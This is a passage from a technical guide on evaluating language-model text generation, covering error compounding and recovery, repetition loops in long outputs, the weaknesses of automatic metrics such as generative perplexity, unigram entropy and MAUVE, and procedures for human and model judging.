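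Wang and colleagues found that retrieval raised the probability of only 42% of the human tokens and lowered it for the other 58%. Perplexity can still improve because the mixing formula limits how much the loss on a token can rise, with no similar limit on the gains. Even if the neighbours give the right token no probability, the mixture keeps 75% of the language model's probability, so the loss rises by at most −ln 0.75, or 0.29. Perplexity fell from 14.8 to 12.6, which lowers the average loss by 0.16, so the 42% of tokens that improved must have gained roughly 0.4 to 0.8 each on average.

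The researchers suggest that the large gains on a minority of tokens don't help much in a 150-token text, where most predictions are slightly worse. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly, for instance by switching retrieval off wherever it makes predictions worse. They chose the retrieval weight for low perplexity and note that another weight might suit generation better.

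Their other explanation is exposure bias. As the generated text grew longer, the entropy of the retrieval probabilities rose faster than that of GPT-2's own probabilities, and the two sets differed increasingly. The system searches its memory using the current context, and generated text may resemble the stored human text less and less. If so, retrieval could also undo GPT-2's recovery from an earlier mistake by bringing back text that resembles the mistake. However, Wang and colleagues plotted these curves only for generated text, not for human continuations, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the model's own writing and how much from length alone.

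The models and their outputs were weak, and the passages all came from Wikipedia, so the result may not hold for better models or for fiction. But it does show that perplexity can fall by 15% without any visible improvement in the writing, even when the decoding rule and the test prompts stay the same.

### Do errors compound?

The best-known argument that long outputs must fail comes from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who applied it to language models in 2023. If each token has a probability $e$ of being an error, the chance that a text of $n$ tokens contains none is

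$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 1% per token, a 30-token output is error-free 74% of the time, a 150-token output 22% of the time, and a 1,000-token output almost never. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same formula also gives reason for optimism, because cutting the error rate tenfold lets outputs be about ten times as long with the same chance of being error-free. At error rate e, half the outputs are error-free at a length of ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e), which is 69 tokens when e is 1% and 693 when e is 0.1%.

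The formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens never undo them. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states the second assumption formally. The second assumption suits a calculation, in which one wrong digit spoils the answer, better than a story, in which an awkward phrase may do no lasting harm.

Suppose instead that a text goes wrong at any token with probability $e$ and gets back on track at any later token with probability $r$. The chance that it is off track at token $t$ is

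$$\frac{e}{e+r}\left[1-(1-e-r)^t\right]$$

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token and never recovers, 78% of texts are off track by token 150. If it also has a 10% chance of recovering at each token, the share off track levels off at 9% and is nearly that high by token 20. The flat gaps that He and colleagues measured look more like this second case. Even with recovery, only 22% of texts reach token 150 without an error. A reader may notice an error in a short output, but in a novel may care more about whether the story gets back on track.

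The 1% is only an illustration. Many continuations of a short prompt are acceptable, so it is often unclear what counts as an error.

#### Evidence that models recover

Models can recover from damaged text without special training. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that small transformers trained only on clean sequences could still give correct outputs after corrupted inputs. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes a test that suits current models. A model writes the first 100 tokens of a solution to a mathematics problem, another model inserts a mistake such as a shifted decimal point, and the first model finishes the solution. The researchers compare its success rate with that on undisturbed solutions. Testers could do the same with stories by changing a character's name or location.

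Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens are easy and that only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and changes of topic, decide whether a text succeeds:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of key tokens, and $e_{\text{key}}$ and $e_{\text{non}}$ are the error rates on key and non-key tokens. Concentrating the errors on a few tokens doesn't by itself change the forecast much. Suppose 14 of 150 tokens are key and all the errors fall on them. To keep the same average of 1.5 errors per text, each key token must be wrong 10.7% of the time, and the chance of an error-free text is 20%, about the same as before.

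The forecast improves only if key tokens become rarer as the text gets longer. A text of 1,500 tokens would have a 20% chance of success with 14 key tokens, and a 0.7% chance with 44, the count if it grows with the square root of length. Arbuzov and colleagues assume such slow growth. But the main measurement they use is Fang and colleagues' finding that about 9% of tokens depend on distant text, and at a fixed percentage the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark has yet measured the number of key tokens and both error rates together.

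#### Evidence that errors breed errors

Errors may also depend on each other in harmful ways. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

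To find out why, the researchers used a context swap in which they controlled the number of errors. They replaced the model's earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse after a flawed one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because a model is trained to predict likely text, a history full of mistakes leads it to predict more mistakes.

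Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to answer correctly instead of continuing the pattern, and the system also removes their earlier reasoning from the context. Deleting the history also helped the other models, but a story generator needs its earlier text to continue the story.

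Three other results also suggest that recovery has limits:

- In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), models worked through long, repetitive tasks, and the error rate per step grew with the length of the task. The fitted growth was between 0.3% and 10% for each added step. At 0.3%, the error rate doubles every 231 steps, and at 10%, every 7.
- *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports what happened when Qwen3-4B restarted from different points in its own failed solutions to competition problems. Restarts from early points often succeeded, but the success rate dropped sharply at some later point and stayed low.
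- Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct themselves by training them on reasoning with artificial mistakes. It didn't significantly improve performance, and models that noticed their own error often went on to repeat it.

These tasks all have right answers, unlike a story. Ordinary prose seems to recover from small flaws over a hundred tokens or so, while a mistake in a chain of reasoning can be permanent, so the formula's steady decline describes neither well. A story can contain both kinds of error, since an awkward sentence does little lasting harm but a character's death in one scene constrains every later one.

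### Why repeated text becomes more probable

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022) found that the probability of a repeated sentence rises almost steadily with each repetition, including when the researchers repeat the sentence by hand. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) reports that the effect is strong under greedy decoding and weaker under sampling.

One cause of looping is that some training documents are repetitive. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to find paths through a diagram, where at each point it could move forward or return to the start. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of returning to the start rose towards 1 as it kept looping. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant.

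A simplified calculation shows why one in a thousand is enough. Suppose an ordinary text repeats its last step with probability 0.3, and a looping text always repeats it. At the start, the chance that the text is a looping one is 0.001. After $m$ repetitions it is

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.3^m}$$

The probability that the text is looping is 29% after five repetitions, 94% after eight and 99% after ten. An accurate model should therefore give another repetition a probability of 50% after five and 96% after eight. Exact repetition is much rarer in ordinary prose. If the chance of each repetition in non-looping text were 1% instead of 30%, two repetitions would make it 91% likely that the text is looping. The model's prediction is reasonable given the preceding text, which the model generated.

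Greedy decoding can also start a loop when the probability of a good continuation is split among several options. In the diagram task, the correct step had a probability of 0.7 in the training data and returning to the start had 0.3. The transformer couldn't tell which of five branches was correct, so it gave each about 0.14. Under greedy decoding, it therefore often returned to the start repeatedly, and only about 5% of its attempts reached the goal. The same problem can occur in open-ended writing even when the model has learned perfectly. If 20 next sentences are equally good and each has a probability of 4%, greedy decoding will choose a stock phrase with a probability of 6% instead.

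Pipis and colleagues found the same problem in models that reason at length about mathematics. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model that produced its training examples, looped in 4%. The small model looped in 51% of its responses to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but the small model's answers remained longer than necessary, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

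*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) separates the risk of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. If each repetition leads to another with probability 0.99, a loop lasts about 100 repetitions on average, and at 0.95 it lasts 20. A small drop in this probability can therefore make loops much shorter without preventing them. Testers should count the outputs that loop and measure how long the loops last, since a tool that returns 30 tokens will cut most loops off before they end.

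Models can still fall into loops when the prompt is short. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports on text that models wrote from almost empty prompts, without the usual chat formatting. About 6.8% of the outputs contained degenerate text, often with long repeated phrases. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. Ordinary perplexity tests would miss this difference because they don't include such prompts.

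### Recent models over thousands of tokens

In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) disabled the end-of-text token so that ten open models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, would write 16,000 tokens each. A model judge scored 1,500-token passages from 1 to 10. At a temperature of 1, scores started at about 5 and fell to about 2.5 under every truncation rule the researchers used. With top-p, min-p and three similar rules, 95 to 100% of the outputs ended in a loop, about as many as with greedy decoding. At this temperature, these rules usually left the model only one or two tokens to choose from. With pure sampling, 41% of the outputs ended in a loop.

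Forcing a model to continue exaggerates the problem. When the researchers let the models stop and then repeatedly asked them to continue, the final passages scored 3.8 to 4.5, and half of the top-p outputs ended in a loop. On prompts that asked for at least 2,000 words, with no forced continuation, 90 to 93% of the outputs at a temperature of 1 were free of loops and coherent throughout. A test should therefore end outputs the way the product does. Interactive fiction is closer to the first setup, because the player keeps asking for more.

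Roush and colleagues also had models continue human novels from as far as 128,000 tokens into the book. The quality gap between good and bad decoding rules was no larger there than near the beginning. They concluded that the trouble comes from the length of the model's output rather than the length of its prompt. This evidence is indirect because it concerns the gap between the rules, not the quality of the text itself.

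Removing the loops doesn't restore quality. A penalty on repeated phrases cut the share of forced outputs that ended in a loop from 95–100% to 27–38%, but the judge's scores changed by at most 0.2 points. Someone who measured only repetition would think the penalty had solved the problem.

Even models trained for long outputs can repeat themselves heavily. *POLARIS* (2026) found that in a typical story by LongWriter-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model, 58% of the non-empty lines were exact copies of earlier lines. The model also wrote about 11,000 words when the prompt called for 2,000 to 3,000, which left more room for repetition.

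Quality can start to decline late in a text. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) includes a story that reads normally through chapter 18, turns into a string of loosely connected words in chapter 19, and ends in a loop. A rater who read only the first few chapters would have missed the failure. Raters should see passages from the beginning, middle and end of long outputs, and the tester should report a separate score for each.

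## Score generated text with automatic metrics

Tests of decoding rules and long outputs produce thousands of texts per model, too many for people to read. Automatic metrics can score them all quickly, but each measures a proxy for quality, such as predictability or variety, and some bad text scores well on every proxy. Before trusting a metric, a tester should know which bad texts it misses and how many outputs it needs.

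### Generative perplexity

Ordinary perplexity measures how well the tested model predicts human text. Generative perplexity reverses the roles: a second, fixed model, the scorer, predicts the text that the tested model wrote. For an output of $n$ tokens, with $r$ as the scorer's probability,

$$\text{generative perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln r(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

For a set of outputs, testers average the losses first and then take the exponential.

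Research on diffusion language models relies on this score. Such a model starts from a sequence of blanks or noise and fills in many positions at once, over several steps. It can reach the same text by an enormous number of paths, and the text's exact probability is a sum over all of them, which generally can't be calculated. Researchers therefore score text the model generates, usually with GPT-2 Large.

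Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show what changes when the roles reverse. Let $P$ be the distribution of human texts of length $L$, $G$ the generator's distribution and $R$ the scorer's. Ordinary perplexity, here of the scorer itself, and generative perplexity then split as follows:

$$L \ln(\text{perplexity}) = H(P) + D_{KL}(P \,\|\, R) \qquad L \ln(\text{generative perplexity}) = H(G) + D_{KL}(G \,\|\, R)$$

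Ordinary perplexity includes the entropy of the test text, which is the same for every model. Generative perplexity includes the entropy of the generator's own output, so a model can improve its score by writing less varied text.

Suppose the scorer gives four possible outputs probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A generator that matches these probabilities exactly has a generative perplexity of 3.6. A generator that always returns the most probable output scores 2.5, the best possible value. The divergence term doesn't correct this. It grows when a generator produces text to which the scorer assigns low probability, but it doesn't penalize a generator for omitting half of the subjects in human text.

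#### Length, repetition and punctuation

In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from high-quality Wikipedia articles. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Perplexity fell as passages grew longer and became fairly stable beyond 100 tokens.

One of their examples has two sentences about the emperor Nero, with 17 and 10 tokens. Scored separately, the sentences have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9, and averaging the log-probabilities over all 27 tokens gives a perplexity of 107. Scored as one text, the same words have a perplexity of 60.6, because the first sentence helps the scorer predict the second. A model that stops early can therefore score worse than one that keeps writing.

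Wang and colleagues then damaged the passages by repeating their final tokens:

| Change to the passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated three times | 14 | 0% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating one token raised the perplexity of most passages but nearly halved the average, because a few short passages have enormous perplexities that dominate it. Averaging the losses before taking the exponential greatly reduces the effect of these outliers. In one set of passages, deleting only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280, and short passages changed most.

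OLMo 2 13B, a newer scorer than GPT-2, has the same problems with length and repetition. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used it in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* to score text from models that they had pushed towards or away from a topic. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of zero with a model judge's fluency ratings. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the short, correct question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had 50.31.

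Among the metrics in that study that took little compute, the type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) predicted fluency best, with a correlation of 0.81. Many of the worst outputs were loops, which are easy to detect because repetition lowers the ratio. Macocco and colleagues doubt that it would detect subtler faults, and a random list of different words would score perfectly.

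Generative perplexity works better when all outputs have the same length and few of them repeat. Franca and Tong tested 12 trained models that each wrote texts of up to 1,024 tokens, and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between generative perplexity and a model judge's ratings. Generative perplexity can therefore work as a fluency score after a tester removes looping text. For short outputs, the tester should cut every text to the same length and give the scorer the prompt as context, but average the loss over the output alone. The tester can then compare the result with the score for human continuations of the same prompts, cut to the same length.

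Aiming for the perplexity of human text instead of the lowest perplexity is sensible, but a close match doesn't guarantee good text. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta et al., 2021) describes a sampler that picks the first 15% of tokens at random and then chooses the rest so that the overall perplexity approaches that of human text. Its output is nonsense, but its perplexity was within 0.05 of the human value, while top-p sampling from GPT-2 was 1.54 away.

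#### Unigram entropy

Researchers know that loops lower generative perplexity, so they usually report unigram entropy beside it. If $\hat p(w)$ is the share of a text's tokens that are $w$, then

$$H_{\text{uni}} = -\sum_{w} \hat p(w) \ln \hat p(w)$$

If each word is a token, "the cat saw the dog" has a unigram entropy of 1.33. Five different words would have an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61, and one word repeated five times would have zero. The reported figure is the average over all outputs.

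A text's entropy depends on its length. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reports entropies between 5.37 and 5.55 for the middle half of the texts in the validation set of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. A 30-token output can't exceed ln 30, or about 3.4, so a tester needs a separate range from human text for each output length.

Both measures are averages over single outputs, so they don't detect repetition across outputs. For example, if a fluent paragraph has a perplexity of 15 and a typical unigram entropy for its length, a program that prints it 1,000 times gets a generative perplexity of 15 and the same entropy, and so does well on both measures.

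Franca and Tong went further and wrote four samplers that have no trained parameters and whose output makes no sense:

- Top-k IID draws every token independently from the k most common tokens in the training text.
- Mirror draws half a text in the same way and then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic prints the k most common tokens in order of frequency, over and over, and so returns the same text every time.
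- Phrase bank strings together common five-token phrases.

They compared these samplers with trained models using 1,024 texts from each. Self-BLEU, in the table, measures how much the texts in a set share word sequences, and is 1 when all the texts are identical. Plaid, MDLM and CoBit-M are diffusion models.

| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | Self-BLEU | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
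| Human text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.051 | 0.896 |
| Ordinary transformer | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.047 | 0.925 |
| MDLM | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.044 | 0.827 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.545 | 0.307 |
| Periodic, k = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| Mirror, k = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.276 | 0.010 |
| Top-k IID, k = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.144 | 0.004 |

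Periodic scores better on generative perplexity than every trained model except CoBit-M, and it has the highest unigram entropy of all. It repeats the same 400 tokens, which are hard to predict the first time and easy after that. If the repeats added almost no loss, an average loss of 7.6 on the first 400 tokens would produce the overall score of 19.6. With other values of k, Periodic reached perplexities of 4.7 to 7.1, far below human text, while its unigram entropy stayed in the range of the trained models. On a collection of shorter news texts, Periodic scored 29.4 and human text 56.9.

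CoBit-M, a real model, has a similar fault. It has the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models in the table, but its outputs resemble each other, and it scored worst of those models on the metrics that compare whole sets of text.

Position-wise entropy detects copies better. It is the entropy of the tokens that appear at each position across all outputs, averaged over positions. For 1,000 copies of one paragraph, it is zero because every copy has the same token at each position. With $n$ outputs it can't exceed $\ln n$, which is 4.6 for 100 outputs, so comparing models requires the same number of outputs from each.

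Position-wise entropy does not detect Mirror's repetition, because each output repeats itself but differs from the other outputs at every position. Franca and Tong also tried dividing generative perplexity by the exponential of position-wise entropy to get one corrected score. Mirror scored better on it than every trained diffusion model they tested.

### Perplexity leads without better text

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, prove that the problem extends beyond perplexity and unigram entropy to any two scores that grade outputs one at a time. A generator that returns only one or two different texts can match any optimal trade-off between the two average scores. If each possible text is a point with one score on each axis, a generator's averages are a weighted mean of those points. The best weighted means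 lie on the outer edge, which consists of single points and straight lines between two of them. Using a stronger model as the scorer doesn't help, because the problem comes from grading texts separately.

Their alternative, GroupEval, gives a model judge eight outputs from one generator at a time. The judge rates each output and sorts the usable ones into kinds that differ in content or purpose. If $V$ of the $n$ outputs are usable and $p_k$ is the share of kind $k$ among them, the diversity score is

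$$10 \cdot \frac{V}{n} \cdot \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln n}$$

Eight outputs score 0 if they are all the same kind, 3.3 if they are split evenly between two kinds, and 10 if they are all different kinds. Quality has a separate score from 0 to 10.

Amin and colleagues used GroupEval to compare MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a distilled model meant to produce good text in few steps. At 16 steps, DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 4.6 times lower, but the two models were judged equal in quality and MDLM's diversity score was 2.6 points higher. DiDi-Instruct had lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, while MDLM had higher quality in seven and tied in the eighth. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which lowers perplexity and can leave unigram entropy high. Each comparison used only 40 outputs per model, rated by a single model judge, but the direction of the results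 was consistent across comparisons.

Lower perplexity sometimes accompanied better text. When the same researchers sampled MDLM at a temperature of 0.9 and with less precise random numbers, which make rare tokens rarer, its generative perplexity at 1,024 steps fell from 107.1 to 21.8. Judged quality rose from 5.15 to 5.47 and diversity from 8.07 to 8.75. Unigram entropy fell from 5.63 to 5.01, which would have misled a tester who used it to measure variety, because the outputs covered more subjects even though they used fewer different words.

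#### Comparing curves

Temperature alone can change which model looks best. Pynadath and colleagues compared three diffusion models at three sets of temperatures and got three different rankings, although every unigram entropy looked reasonable. This happens because generative perplexity depends on both the generator's entropy and its distance from the scorer. If the distance stays the same and the entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, generative perplexity falls by 26%.

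Pynadath and colleagues propose a remedy called a generative frontier. They run each model at a range of temperatures, plot generative perplexity against unigram entropy, and compare the curves where the entropies match. This measures quality at equal diversity, with automatic scores for both. A model with lower perplexity at every entropy better imitates the scorer's distribution, provided that unigram entropy ranks the models' true entropies correctly. In their tests, Duo did best when they matched the models to the entropy of human text, and CANDI did best when they matched them to the perplexity of human text.

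A frontier is useful for ranking similar models whose outputs are already known to differ from each other. Otherwise, it can reward a model like Periodic, which has the highest unigram entropy in Franca and Tong's comparison but a true entropy of zero. Unigram entropy is also far too large to use directly in the formula, because it ignores how strongly each word constrains the next. For human text, the logarithm of 17.1 is 2.84, and subtracting the unigram entropy of 5.48 gives a divergence of −2.64, though a divergence can't be negative.

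### Repetition and diversity statistics

Simple counts catch loops without a scorer. Researchers often use a diversity score that multiplies the shares of distinct word sequences of two, three and four tokens, as defined by Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*:

$$\text{diversity} = \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct sequences of } n \text{ tokens}}{\text{all sequences of } n \text{ tokens}}$$

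"We waited and we waited and we waited" has three distinct word pairs out of seven, three distinct triples out of six and three distinct sequences of four out of five. Its diversity is the product of these fractions, 0.43 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 13%. In Su and Xu's tests with GPT-2 XL, greedy decoding scored 1 to 4% and the sampling rules scored 87 to 96%.

A high diversity score is weak evidence of quality. Typical sampling, a rule that favours tokens of average surprise, had the highest diversity on all three kinds of text, at 95 to 96%, but on news prompts human raters preferred a rival rule's output 77% of the time and typical sampling's 8%. The score also measures repetition only within each output, so 1,000 copies of a good paragraph would pass. Self-BLEU or position-wise entropy is needed to measure repetition between outputs.

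Su and Xu pair diversity with a score they call coherence, the average log-probability that a separate model assigns to the output after the prompt. Coherence is the negative log of generative perplexity, so a coherence of −1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4.0. It also rewards repetition. Greedy decoding got the best coherence of all the decoding rules they compared, even though its output loops.

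### MAUVE

MAUVE compares two whole sets of texts, so it can detect both bad outputs and missing variety. Pillutla and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Collect a set of human texts and a set of generated texts, with the same kinds of prompts and the same lengths.
2. Embed every text, which means using a language model to turn it into a vector. The original version uses GPT-2 Large.
3. Cluster all the vectors together, so that similar texts fall into the same group. The original version uses 500 clusters.
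4. Count the share of human texts and the share of generated texts in each cluster. These shares are the distributions $P$ and $Q$.
5. Compare each distribution with mixtures of the two and combine the results into one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the distributions are identical.

The mixtures avoid a familiar problem. If the model never writes the kind of text in some cluster, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is infinite, as perplexity can be under top-p sampling. MAUVE instead measures both distributions against $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q$ for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each $\lambda$ gives one point on a curve:

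$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)}\right)$$

MAUVE is the area under this curve, and $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. Suppose there are three clusters, with human shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and model shares of 0.8, 0.2 and 0. At $\lambda$ = 0.5 the mixture is 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1. The divergence from the mixture is 0.12 for the model and 0.06 for the human texts, which gives the point (0.54, 0.73) when $c$ = 5. Identical distributions would give (1, 1) for every $\lambda$, and an area of 1.

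To test MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues had 214 crowd workers compare continuations from eight combinations of GPT-2 size and decoding rule. MAUVE's rank correlation with how human-like people found the text was 0.95, against 0.81 for generative perplexity, though eight settings of one model family are a narrow test. MAUVE also fell steadily as outputs got longer, matching the known decline in quality, while generative perplexity showed no consistent trend. Franca and Tong's trivial samplers all had MAUVE scores of 0.01 or less.

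#### Sample size and embedding model

The original experiments used 5,000 outputs per setting, and smaller sets change the result. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, bound the error of a close relative of MAUVE, for $k$ clusters and $n$ texts, by terms that grow in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} + \frac{k}{n} + \frac{1}{k}$$

More clusters capture finer differences but leave fewer texts in each. With 500 clusters, reducing the sample from 5,000 texts to 1,000 raises the square-root term from 0.32 to 0.71.

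MAUVE scores depend on sample size. Franca and Tong found that every trained model scored higher with 128 texts than with 1,024. On web text, the two sample sizes ranked the models somewhat differently, with a correlation of 0.81, and Duo fell from fourth place to eighth as the sample grew. *SOL* (2026), which proposes a rival score, found that MAUVE falls as the sample grows if the number of clusters grows with it. If the number of clusters is fixed, the score for two sets of real text rises towards 1. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the sample sizes and cluster counts match. A tester can find the practical ceiling by scoring one set of human texts against another.

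The choice of embedding model can matter as much. When Franca and Tong compared diffusion models, changing the embedding model moved one of them from second place to ninth. With the embedding model fixed, MAUVE and three other distance measures gave nearly identical rankings. A tester therefore learns more from running MAUVE with two embedding models than from adding a second distance formula. Pillutla and colleagues did get almost the same ranking with the language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a correlation of 0.993), but the variants they compared, which were sizes and decoding rules of the same few models, differed greatly in quality.

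Franca and Tong also propose a score that needs no embedding model. It fits one text compressor to human text and another to generated text, then measures how many extra bits each compressor needs for the other kind. For a diffusion model called ELF-M, the human-text compressor needed 0.05 extra bits per byte on the model's outputs, and the generated-text compressor needed 0.18 on human text. The outputs therefore resembled human text but lacked much of its variety. The compressors use at most two and a half characters of context, so the score can't show whether a story makes sense.

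#### Disagreement with human raters

Su and Xu found a clear case in which MAUVE and people disagreed. They compared two decoding rules on GPT-2 XL with 32-token prompts. Contrastive decoding picks the token whose probability under a large model most exceeds its probability under a small one. Contrastive search picks from the top few tokens and avoids those too similar to the text so far. Four raters judged pairs of outputs for 150 prompts, choosing the text more likely to be human:

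| Prompts | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | Raters preferring decoding | Raters preferring search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92% | 84% | 30% | 69% |
| Wikipedia | 91% | 78% | 33% | 65% |
| Stories | 93% | 85% | 32% | 67% |

Human ratings and MAUVE scores may conflict partly because a rater compares two texts, while MAUVE also depends on whether the whole set is as varied as human writing. MAUVE was also computed on only the first 128 tokens of outputs up to 256 tokens long, so it missed any repetition that began later.

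*Adaptive Contrastive Search* (2024) found the same conflict with another decoding rule. Its text scored higher on MAUVE than text from contrastive search, but people rated it less coherent and fluent. Cutting the texts at a different length also changed which rule MAUVE ranked best, so it makes sense to cut them at the length the product will output.

*On the Usefulness of Embeddings* (2022) helps explain which features of text MAUVE is sensitive to. MAUVE's clusters changed when the researchers damaged the syntax or coherence of texts, but not when they made several kinds of surface-level change.

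The original method embeds each text with its prompt, which distorts the score when outputs are short. If a 35-token human prompt precedes a 30-token output, more than half of every "generated" text is human-written, which makes all the models look closer to human writing. Embedding only the outputs avoids this, but the score then doesn't measure whether an output fits its prompt.

### HUSE

HUSE, which Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang introduced in 2019 and Holtzman and colleagues used to compare decoding rules, also uses human ratings. A classifier tries to identify which texts the model wrote, using two numbers for each text: the average human rating of how typical it seems, and its log-probability under the model divided by its length. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means that it is always right.

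Ratings detect nonsense but not repetition. A generator that returns copies of one fluent paragraph gets high ratings, but it gives that paragraph a probability near 1 and human texts a probability near 0, so the classifier can easily tell the copies from the human texts.

HUSE requires many human ratings. Holtzman and colleagues used 4,000 per decoding rule. With 200 human and 200 generated passages, chance alone gives HUSE a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the 0.03 gap they found between the best top-p and top-k settings. HUSE also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. If a decoding rule excludes some tokens, HUSE needs a fix such as Holtzman and colleagues' 10% mixture, and the score then applies to a slightly different generator from the one in the product.

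### A set of scores and a check on it

Franca and Tong recommend reporting several scores whose weaknesses differ: ratings from a capable model judge, unigram and position-wise entropy, and distances between whole sets of text that use different representations. For a product that continues prompts, a workable set is:

| Score | Faults it catches | Bad text that passes | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
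| Generative perplexity given the prompt, compared with human text | Incoherence, text unrelated to the prompt | Loops, copies, text built to match the human value | A few hundred |
| Diversity of word sequences within each output | Loops | Lists of random words | A few hundred |
| Position-wise entropy and Self-BLEU | The same output again and again | Varied nonsense | About 1,000, equal for all models |
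| MAUVE with two embedding models | Nonsense, missing variety | Good text that ignores the prompt, if only outputs are embedded | 1,000 to 5,000, equal for all models |

The number of outputs needed to compare models by generative perplexity depends on how much the average loss varies between outputs. If its standard deviation is 0.8, two perplexities must differ by about 25% for the gap to exceed twice its standard error with 100 outputs per model, or by about 7% with 1,000. HUSE is mainly worth using when a tester is already collecting human ratings.

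These scores should serve as filters before anyone ranks models by quality. A tester first drops any setting whose outputs loop more than human text does or resemble each other more than human continuations do. People or a model judge can then rate the remaining outputs to rank the models. If the ratings came first, a model that returns only a few excellent texts could win.

Franca and Tong also advise checking that any proposed score ranks trivial samplers last. The tester runs them through the same software, prompts and sample sizes as the real candidates. A useful group is:

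- one fluent paragraph, returned for every prompt;
- the most common tokens in order, repeated to the required length;
- random common tokens, with the second half a copy of the first;
- common phrases joined at random;
- human continuations, each attached to the wrong prompt.

If any of these beats a real candidate on a score, that score can't rank models by itself, though it may still work as a filter for another fault. Periodic, for instance, rules out unigram entropy as a measure of variety, and the single paragraph rules out any score that rates each output separately. The mismatched human texts are the hardest to reject because they are fluent, varied and distributed exactly like human writing. Their MAUVE score, computed on outputs alone, is close to the maximum. Only a score that depends on the prompt can rank them below a model that continues the prompt it received.

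## Compare short outputs with human and model judges

Automatic scores can help you decide which settings to drop, but not which of two decent models people would rather read. For short outputs, the usual test is to have a judge read a prompt and a continuation from each model, then pick the better continuation. The judges should be people if the product is for people. A language model can judge faster and more cheaply, but its choices on creative writing often differ from people's.

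### The procedure

1. Draw prompts at random from those that users type, or write prompts that fit the specification of use.
2. Have each model write several outputs per prompt, such as five, with its own best decoding settings and the product's trimming rules. Pair the outputs at random and keep the bad ones.
3. Give both models the same length limit.
4. Remove anything that reveals the source, and shuffle which output comes first in each comparison.
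5. Ask one question, such as "Which continuation would you rather keep reading?"
6. Let judges call a tie, and ask them for a sentence or two of explanation.

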